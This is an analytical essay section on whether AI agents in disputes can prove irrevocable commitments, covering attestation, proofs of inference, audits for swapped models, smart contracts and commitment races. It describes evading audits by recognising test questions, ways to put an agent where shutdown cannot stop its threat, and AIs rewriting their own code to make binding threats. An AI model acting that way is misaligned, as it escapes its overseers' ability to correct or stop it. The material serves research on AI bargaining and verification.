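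With hardware attestation, B trusts the chip's maker instead of A's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on recent Intel and Nvidia hardware. The program starts inside a protected environment, which is meant to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering it. The hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. B checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects. If the weights load later, the measured program must also check their hash, and B must verify that it does.

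Attestation slows a model only slightly when it is configured well. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, tested a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The protected environment reduced a model's output by about 1 to 3 percent when they configured it well, and by 30 to 40 percent with some standard software. It slowed training by 10 to 13 percent. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) measured a loss of 4 to 8 percent on Nvidia's older H100.

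These studies measured speed, but security is the greater concern. Researchers have used physical attacks to break attestation on commercially available server hardware, so that a machine could pass the check while running its work outside the protected environment. Intel (2025) responded by repeating that it considers such attacks out of scope. *PAL*M* (2026), which extends attestation to properties of a model, also excludes physical attacks. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the field has moved towards hardware with very low overhead, even when that means less resistance to physical attack.

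This is a serious gap for B, because the party it suspects may own the machine. B can rely more on attestation if someone with no interest in the dispute keeps the hardware.

Attestation also identifies the software without showing which machine is at the other end of the connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined seven methods of tying attestation to a connection, and that none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine. B could therefore verify a genuine A and end up negotiating with something else.

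### Proving that an answer came from given weights

A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't require trusting the chip maker. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the general idea. The provider commits to a particular model by publishing a fingerprint of it, then proves that each response came from that model.

To produce a proof, the provider rewrites the model's calculation as a large set of equations. The proof shows that the provider knows intermediate values that satisfy all of them, and can do so without revealing the weights. A neural network's computation is mostly adding up products, and Xia and colleagues explain how a verifier can check a huge sum without repeating it. In each round, the verifier sends a random number that a cheating prover could not have predicted, and the number of terms left to check halves. A sum of about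 a billion terms takes 30 rounds. B can check the finished proof in milliseconds to seconds, but has to trust the cryptography and make sure that the equations describe the right calculation.

Producing proofs takes a lot of computation, but the time needed has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a model with 7 billion parameters. The systems that Xia and colleagues list take between about 0.02 and 0.94 seconds per token. The slowest of these times is for a model with 270 million parameters and the fastest is for one with 31 billion, so the figures are not directly comparable. *Sable* (2026) needs 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token than zkLLM, a system from 2024. Part of that improvement comes from faster hardware, and Sable's proofs do not yet hide the weights.

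Anthropic released its own prototype, FlashProve, as open-source software in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. That would heavily burden a service with millions of users, but B may need proof of only one decision. Even at 0.94 seconds per token, proving an exchange of 1,000 tokens would take about 16 minutes.

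A provider can save money by proving only a random sample of the calculation. In one test, *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) cut the time to 22 percent of a full proof's, but the sample had only an 11 percent chance of including any particular false step. Song's FlashProve-Next, a separate project from Anthropic's, also uses samples. By default, it may accept a response in which nearly half the tokens break the model's rules for choosing them.

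That tolerance is reasonable for catching a company that sells a cheap model as an expensive one, because the company would save almost no money by changing only a few words. But a bluffer may need to change only the one word that indicates whether it will fight. Reducing the tolerance to 10 percent would require about 6.6 times as many samples, and one altered word in a long response could still go undetected.

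According to Song, full proofs usually cover a version of the model that uses simpler arithmetic than the one in service. The two versions can give different answers on long texts or when two words are almost equally likely. When they do, an honest provider can't prove its response, and B might mistake a committed A for a bluffer.

A valid proof doesn't show that anyone acted on the answer. Song's system shows that the provider holds a record of the right calculation, but it doesn't show which machine did what. A's owner could compute a committed response, prove it and then do something else. B also has to decide whether to refuse before it sees A's response. A could prove in advance how its weights respond to the exact message it would receive if B refused, but B would still have to trust the owner to deliver that message and carry out the response.

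### Statistical tests for a swapped model

If A's owner offers no proof, B can compare A's messages with what the inspected model would be likely to write. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents such a test. The auditor uses its own copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising each response would be if that model had written it. Honest providers may use different settings, so the test first adjusts for differences that affect all the responses together. It then counts the responses that are still very surprising and reports a substitution if there are more than an honest provider would be likely to produce.

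The test used 200 requests per audit and cost less than 16 cents in fees. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a substitute wrote 10 percent of the responses, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never detected it at that level, and detected it only 7 percent of the time when it wrote a quarter of the responses.

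This is a poor match for B's problem. A decoy could differ from the real A only in whether it backs down, and the two might write almost identically until B refuses. The test also needs many messages, but a single one may be decisive. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that dishonest providers might also avoid detection by recognising test questions, or by mixing responses from the right model with responses from the substitute. Statistical tests can therefore expose a careless substitution, but passing one is weak evidence that A will fight.

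### What else determines how the agent acts

Even if B knows that the committed model is running, whether the commitment is irrevocable depends on the rest of the deployment. A's owner can retrain the model, replace it or switch it off, and B cannot tell by testing the weights whether the owner will do so.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, divide an agent into a model and the software around it. One part of this software, the harness, turns the model's outputs into actions and reports the results back to the model. It may require human approval before certain actions. Other software gives the model tools and a memory. Even if the model always chooses to fight, the owner can undo the commitment by changing something else:

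| What the owner changes | What happens after B refuses |
|---|---|
| The prompt | The model reads new instructions to accept 40 |
| The memory | The model finds a record that B has already agreed to 60 |
| The harness | The model chooses to fight, but a person has to approve it |
| The tools | The model chooses to fight and has no means of doing so |
| The number of copies | A second copy with authority to settle accepts 40 |

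Some of these changes are easier to detect than others. FlashProve-Next's fingerprint includes hidden prompts as well as weights, so a new prompt would invalidate the proof. But Song excludes from the proof any check on whether information from outside tools is true. An owner who wanted to avoid a fight could give the model a false report that B had conceded, and every step of the model's calculation would still be correct.

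A second copy is harder to deal with because B has no reason to object to it. If the owner lets another copy negotiate and honours whatever it agrees to, the first copy's commitment no longer protects the demand for 60. B would have to know that no other agent or person could settle on the owner's behalf.

An agent might also try to bind itself. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AGI might change its own utility function, which describes its goals, so that others will believe its promises and threats. Others would have to be able to observe at least part of that function. But the change would bind only that version of the agent, and an owner with a backup could restore the earlier one.

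Most owners will want to keep such powers. Reid and colleagues treat people's ability to intervene as an important safeguard and note that agents leave people fewer opportunities to use it. An owner who follows ordinary safety advice will therefore be able to stop A, so B should assume that A's owner can do this unless it sees evidence otherwise.

### What could make a deployment binding

One option is a smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together). Normally, nobody can change such a program unless its author has left a way to do so. A's owner could make the 15-unit pledge from the earlier example through a contract that destroys the units if A accepts less than 60. The owner would then rather fight than overrule A.

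The contract can respond only to what appears on the ledger or what someone reports to it. After B refuses, the two sides could officially agree on 60 for A and 40 for B, and A's owner could then secretly return 20 units to B. The owner would end up with 40 and keep its deposit. Both sides would prefer this to a fight, so if B expects such a deal, it has good reason to refuse. The contract also can't start a fight by itself, unless the fight consists of moving or destroying assets it controls.

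A bank or another third party could instead hold the deposit, look for secret payments, and judge whether A had really backed down. But it might be mistaken or agree to release the deposit, just as the third party in Schelling's house sale could accept a small sum to cancel the bet. The deposit must also be larger than what the owner would save by backing down. The owner would save only 10 units here, but if a fight cost the owner 60 units instead of 20, fighting would be worth −10, and the deposit would have to exceed 50.

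The owner could also put A somewhere that nobody can reach, for instance on a protected machine that accepts no updates. Attestation could show B that the program has no function for receiving new instructions. However, an operator who can't change the program could still stop it from carrying out its threat by shutting it down. *PAL*M* does not try to protect against anyone who shuts the system down.

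The owner could avoid this weakness by making the fight the default, so that it starts unless A sends a message to prevent it. Switching A off would then cause the fight, but so would a power cut or a lost connection, even if B had already conceded. If such accidents caused a fight in 5 percent of disputes, B would get 39.5 units on average by conceding, and the two sides together would lose an average of 2 units to the accidents. B would also have to be sure that nobody had kept a way to stop the fight once it began.

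### Whether the owner will overrule the agent

If the owner can still reach A, B needs to know what the owner would do after a refusal. With the payoffs in the main example, the owner would rather back down than fight, so it would overrule A, and the threat is a bluff even though A would never yield.

Owners with low enough costs would let the fight go ahead. That is a quarter of owners if the owner's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, as in the version where B made the demand. If B calls, it then takes the same gamble as in that version, where A had no commitment. Proving A's disposition therefore gains the owner nothing, because B still has to guess the owner's costs.

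The owner can promise not to interfere, but an owner who intends to interfere can make the same promise. B can get better evidence by examining the owner's finances, deposits and record in earlier disputes. An owner with many agents has some reason to let one of them fight, because opponents who saw the owner overrule that agent would be quicker to challenge the others. B can't get this evidence from A's weights, because it concerns the person or company that owns A.

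An owner who might not be able to intervene in time can make matters worse. Suppose B knows that A is committed and that the owner would overrule A but has only a 40 percent chance of reaching it before the fight begins. A refusal then leads to a fight 60 percent of the time. This is below the two-thirds threshold, so B calls, and the average loss is 24 units. If the owner could always reach A, B would still call, but there would be no fights. If the owner could never reach A, B would concede.

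The owner may not be the only one who can intervene. A company that hosts A could disconnect it, and a court or regulator could order the owner to stop it. If the owner, the host and a regulator each have an independent 15 percent chance of preventing the fight, the chance that it goes ahead is

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61.

B would therefore call a threat from an agent it knew was committed, even though each of the three would probably leave that agent alone.

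## What reliable proof does to the incentive to commit

Suppose someone solved all these problems, so that A could prove that it would fight for 60 units and that nobody could stop it. In the main example there would be no more fights. But in that example, 40 percent of As are committed regardless of what B can see. If agents choose whether to commit, their choice will depend on whether they can prove their commitment.

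Without proof, A has little reason to commit. If B concedes, a bluff and a real commitment both bring A 60 units. If B calls, a bluffer can back down and get 40, while a committed A gets 30. If B understands this, it will expect A not to be committed and will call every claim. A then does best to admit that it is free and take an even split.

With proof, A gets 60 if it commits and 50 if it doesn't, so it commits. There is still no fight, but B's share falls from 50 to 40. Proof still prevents fights involving the agents that will be committed anyway, perhaps because a developer fixed their policy without thinking about who could see it.

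### When both sides can commit

Now suppose that A and B can each commit to demanding 60. They choose at the same moment, and every commitment is genuine and becomes visible once both have chosen. If both stay free, they split the units evenly. A's payoff comes first:

| | B commits | B stays free |
|---|---|---|
| A commits | 30, 30 | 60, 40 |
| A stays free | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Game theorists call this pattern Chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other to see who will swerve. A should commit if it expects B to stay free, and stay free if it expects B to commit. In two equilibria, exactly one side commits and nobody fights, but the game doesn't determine which side commits.

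In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random. If B commits with probability p, A is willing to do either when

30p + 60(1 − p) = 40p + 50(1 − p), so p = 1/2.

Each side then commits half the time, both are committed in 25 percent of disputes, and the average loss is 10 units.

That is more than the 8 units lost when only A could be committed and B couldn't check, but the two figures come from different games. In the earlier game, a fixed share of As were committed, and fights happened because B suspected a bluff. In this one nobody suspects a bluff, and fights happen because each side commits before seeing what the other has done. It is more informative to keep commitment a choice throughout and change only who can commit and what the other side can see:

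| Who can commit to 60 | When the other side can verify it | What happens | A's average | B's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | never | A stays free | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A only | before B responds | A commits, B concedes | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Both | never | both stay free | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Both | after both have chosen | each commits half the time | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Both, A first | before B chooses | A commits, B stays free | 60 | 40 | 0 |

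Proof is what creates the loss in the fourth row, because without it neither side would have a reason to commit.

### Larger demands

The loss also depends on how much the sides can demand. If both can commit to a demand of d, the same calculation gives p = (d − 50)/20:

| Demand | How often each side commits | Chance of a fight | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 25% | 6% | 2.5 |
| 60 | 50% | 25% | 10 |
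| 65 | 75% | 56% | 22.5 |
| 69 | 95% | 90% | 36.1 |

A larger demand increases the gain from being the only one to commit. It also leaves less for the side that gives way, so that side has less to lose by committing too.

In Crawford's 1982 model, both sides can try to commit at the same time, and they reach an impasse if neither backs out. In 2008 the economists Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen studied a simpler version in which each side chooses its own demand and pays a small cost to attempt a commitment. They assumed that each side repeatedly rules out strategies that are always worse than some alternative. If attempts never fail, three outcomes remain. In two of them, one side or the other takes the whole surplus, and the third carries a high risk of conflict. If each attempt succeeds with a probability q below 1, the only remaining outcome is that both sides try to claim the whole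 surplus, and they fight with probability q².

In the dispute over 100 units, claiming the whole surplus means demanding 70. If B's attempt to commit succeeds, A gets 30 whether it concedes or fights, so A loses nothing by committing. If B's attempt fails, a committed A gets 70 instead of 50. Both sides therefore try to commit. When half of attempts succeed, they fight 25 percent of the time. When 90 percent succeed, they fight 81 percent of the time and lose 32.4 units between them on average. In this model, more reliable ways of committing make conflict more common, at least until they become perfectly reliable.

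### The race to commit first

If A can prove its commitment before B chooses, B gets 40 by staying free and 30 by committing, so B stays free. There is no fight, but A ends up with 20 units more than B, which gives both sides a reason to commit first.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that this could push AI systems into disastrous commitments. In his argument, agents that judge actions only by their consequences will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will usually give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do.

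An agent gains by committing only if the other side learns of the commitment before making its own choice. Kokotajlo stresses that committing "first" in this sense does not refer to clock time. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives an example in which two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource, but need time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's commitment.

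Slow verification makes it more likely that both sides end up committed. Suppose each side picks a random moment in the same week to commit, and holds back only if it has already seen proof that the other is committed. Both sides then end up committed in about 27 percent of disputes if proof takes a day to arrive, and in about 1 percent if it takes an hour.

A race also leads agents to commit before they know enough. For example, if A doesn't know B's cost of fighting, it is in the position of the uninformed side in Fearon's model. That side's best demand was 60, which led to a fight a quarter of the time and brought it 52.5 units on average. A could avoid those fights by learning B's cost first, but if B used the delay to commit to 60, A would get only 40.

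Even agents that commit only to resist bullying can end up fighting. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, and a fight would cost A 20 and B 40, so that fighting is worth 30 to A and 10 to B. A thinks a fair split gives both the same gain over fighting, which means 60 for A and 40 for B. B thinks an even split is fair. If each has bound itself to fight anyone who demands more than a fair share, they will fight.

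One objection is that capable agents would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the race gives them an incentive to commit before they have thought it through. Another objection is that brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI can commit by changing its own code, may be harder to retaliate against, and may care less about its reputation.

The post has no formal model, and Kokotajlo describes its claims as vaguely stated and weakly held. The race would become more serious if agents could easily prove that nobody could undo their commitments.

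### Why an agent might refuse to look

When A commits first, B does worse because it sees the commitment before it acts. If A knew that B couldn't see the commitment, A would gain nothing by going first. B might therefore want A to know that it won't look.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) includes this option. Before bargaining, each agent can make commitments, prepare, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. An agent that cannot yet make the commitment it wants might close its channel until it is ready, so the other side gains nothing by rushing ahead. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because the other side might do the same. In the dispute over 100 units, both sides would then be choosing simultaneously again.

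*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, originally argued that an advanced AI could resist pressure by not simulating the other side until it had committed. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post now claims only that its solution can stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

A comment on DiGiovanni's post describes how such a rule might work. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own demand leaves, plus half a unit for every unit by which its own share falls short of that demand. If both demand 51, each ends up with 47, but if both demand 60, each ends up with 20, which is worse than fighting. The rule is better than fighting only if both demand less than about 57.

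B may also see the commitment but have reason to doubt it. In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell showed that even slight errors in observation can destroy the advantage of moving first. Suppose an inspection is right 99 percent of the time, and B expects only one A in a thousand to commit. If A appears to be committed, the chance that it really is committed is only 9 percent, because most positive results are errors. B stays free only if this chance is at least one half, so B commits anyway. If A really had committed, the two would fight, so A does better to stay free, which confirms B's expectation that A rarely commits.

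Bagwell showed that, with errors of this kind, the equilibria without randomisation are the same as if both sides had moved at once. In many games, this removes the first mover's advantage completely. In the dispute over 100 units, A can still have the advantage but is no longer guaranteed it. "A commits and B gives way" is still an equilibrium, but so is "B commits and A gives way", even though A moves first.

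Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding randomised strategies. If players can randomise and the errors are small, the game always has an equilibrium close to the outcome under perfect observation, and they argued that this is the equilibrium to expect. Near-perfect proof may therefore be almost as useful as perfect proof, but only if B expects A to use it.

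In 2023 the computer scientists Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer studied games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn what it will do. They found that simulation allows outcomes that are better for both players when the only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulating player can't trust the other. In some other games, simulation makes both worse off.

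In the dispute over 100 units, if B always simulates A, then A always commits and gets 60. If B can instead choose whether to give up 1 unit to simulate A, there is an equilibrium in which A commits 10 percent of the time, while B simulates a third of the time and otherwise commits without simulating. They fight in about 7 percent of disputes, and the average loss, including what B gives up to simulate, is 3 units instead of 10. B averages 57 and A only 40. The equilibria in which one side always commits and the other always gives way still exist, so being able to simulate does not guarantee this result.

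### When only some opponents can check

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni warn that a partial improvement in credibility could lead to more threats. An agent will make a threat once it is likely enough to work, even if it might fail.

Suppose only A can commit, and it must decide before knowing which B it will face. Some Bs can read A's proof and will concede. The others can't, and they call every claim they can't check. A gets 50 if it stays free. The results are:

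| Bs that can read the proof | A's average if it commits | A's choice | Chance of a fight | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48 | stay free | 0% | 0 |
| 70% | 51 | commit | 30% | 12 |
| 90% | 57 | commit | 10% | 4 |
| 100% | 60 | commit | 0% | 0 |

If better inspection tools spread from 60 to 70 percent of Bs, this would cause fights that didn't happen before. These fights should become rarer as more Bs get the tools, or as Bs without them learn that most claims are now genuine. The transition could still do a lot of damage, particularly if a single fight is catastrophic.

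### Commitments that depend on the other side's

An obvious remedy is for each side to commit to demanding 60 unless it finds that the other has made the same demand. If both do so, they discover the clash and split the units evenly.

But an agent can exploit the exception. DiGiovanni notes that an AI might stick with an unconditional commitment, fearing that others would make high demands if they saw that it would give way. Suppose an agent whose commitment is conditional accepts 40 if the other side is unconditionally committed. The payoffs are then:

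| | B's commitment is unconditional | B's commitment is conditional |
|---|---|---|
| A's commitment is unconditional | 30, 30 | 60, 40 |
| A's commitment is conditional | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

These are exactly the payoffs of the original game, so making a conditional commitment is no different from staying free.

A tougher condition can work. If A will split evenly but fight anyone who demands more than half, and B can see this before choosing, B gets 50 by agreeing and 30 by demanding 60. Two agents with this policy have no reason to abandon it. However, it leads to a fight if an opponent is already bound to demand 60, or if the two sides disagree about what counts as an even split, as in Kokotajlo's example.

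### Replacing the fight with something less harmful

Agents that cannot agree on who should give way may still agree to make their clashes less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every agent at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with an example in which two countries want the same desert and leave the decision to expert commissions. If both commissions send an army, a devastating war follows. The countries can instead tell their commissions to send only a leader, but to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were a war. The commissions face the same choices and payoffs as before, so they should make the same decisions, but a clash between leaders destroys nothing.

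The owners of A and B could similarly tell their agents to toss a coin for the 100 units, instead of fighting, if both are committed to 60. The toss is worth 50 to each owner, but the agents must act as if it were worth only 30. They then commit half the time, as before, and clash in a quarter of disputes. Each owner's average rises from 45 to 50. The owners don't have to predict how often the agents will clash, because the toss is better for both owners whenever the agents would otherwise have fought.

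The instruction to treat the coin toss as a fight is essential. If A's agent acted on the true value of the toss, it would always commit, because committing would get A 50 instead of 40 against a committed B and 60 instead of 50 against a free one. If B's agent still committed only half the time, A would average 55 and B 45. B would then be no better off than without the arrangement.

The owners also have to agree on what replaces the fight. If A will accept only a 60 to 40 split and B only a 40 to 60 split, they have recreated the original dispute. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution. Each side's program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original policies. If the result would be wasteful, each program names a set of outcomes it would accept instead. If the sets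 overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, they follow their original policies.

They prove that, under certain assumptions about what the sides believe, each side is willing to accept a fallback that gives both at least their worst payoff from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither side could do better without the other doing worse. If the only possible settlements were 60 to 40, 50 to 50 and 40 to 60, each side would get at least 40. The two sides would then lose no more than 20 units in total from a clash, instead of 40.

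If any split is possible, however, the worst efficient outcome for a side is to get nothing. The guarantee is then useless in the main example, where a fight is worth 30. If a fight instead cost each side 60 units, it would be worth −10, and the guarantee would make both better off. The method therefore mainly protects against conflicts that are worse than complete surrender.

The proof assumes that neither side will punish the other for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni now thinks the algorithm needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, so the other side has little to lose by bargaining harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk also lists signalling as an obstacle, since an agent might refuse to take part in order to look aggressive.

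### What the agents would have to verify

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the commissions can see each other's instructions and must follow their own. Each country's instruction applies only if the other country gives the matching one. Without that condition, one country could send an army against a country that had sent only its leader. DiGiovanni and colleagues similarly assume that each side can read the other's code exactly and recognise whether it belongs to the agreed kind of program.

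B also needs to know that A has not raised its demands because clashes now do less damage. DiGiovanni's agenda suggests two tests. The first is whether A demands the same as it would if B had refused to take part. The second is whether A demands the same as it would if it had known in advance that B would refuse. If A demands 60 whether or not B takes part, but would have demanded only 50 had it expected B to refuse, it passes the first test and fails the second. Researchers have not settled which test the sides should use.

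Both tests concern what A would have done in other circumstances. This is easy to check in a short program that sets its demand before reading anything about B. It is much harder in a neural network, since the interpretability tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested did not improve predictions of this kind. It is harder still if A's owner chose the demand, because A may contain no record of the reasons for that choice.

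Two approaches might require less verification. One is to give A a surrogate goal, an additional goal that opponents can threaten instead of what A's owner cares about. A would concede to threats against this goal about as readily as to threats against its original goals, but the owner would lose little if an opponent carried out a threat against the surrogate goal. If A's owner also left all the bargaining to A, B might only have to verify that A has the new goal. DiGiovanni lists this as an open question.

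The other approach, in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), uses promises that the sides can check afterwards by watching what happens. For example, the sides could promise to divide the prize according to the result of a harmless game of announced moves, and then play the game. B could notice a broken promise without reading A's code, but something would still have to deter A from breaking it.

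Timing matters for all these methods. An A that has irrevocably committed to fight for 60 cannot later agree to toss a coin, so its owner has to build in that exception beforehand. Owners in a race to commit are less likely to do this, because the other side may commit while they are adding exceptions.
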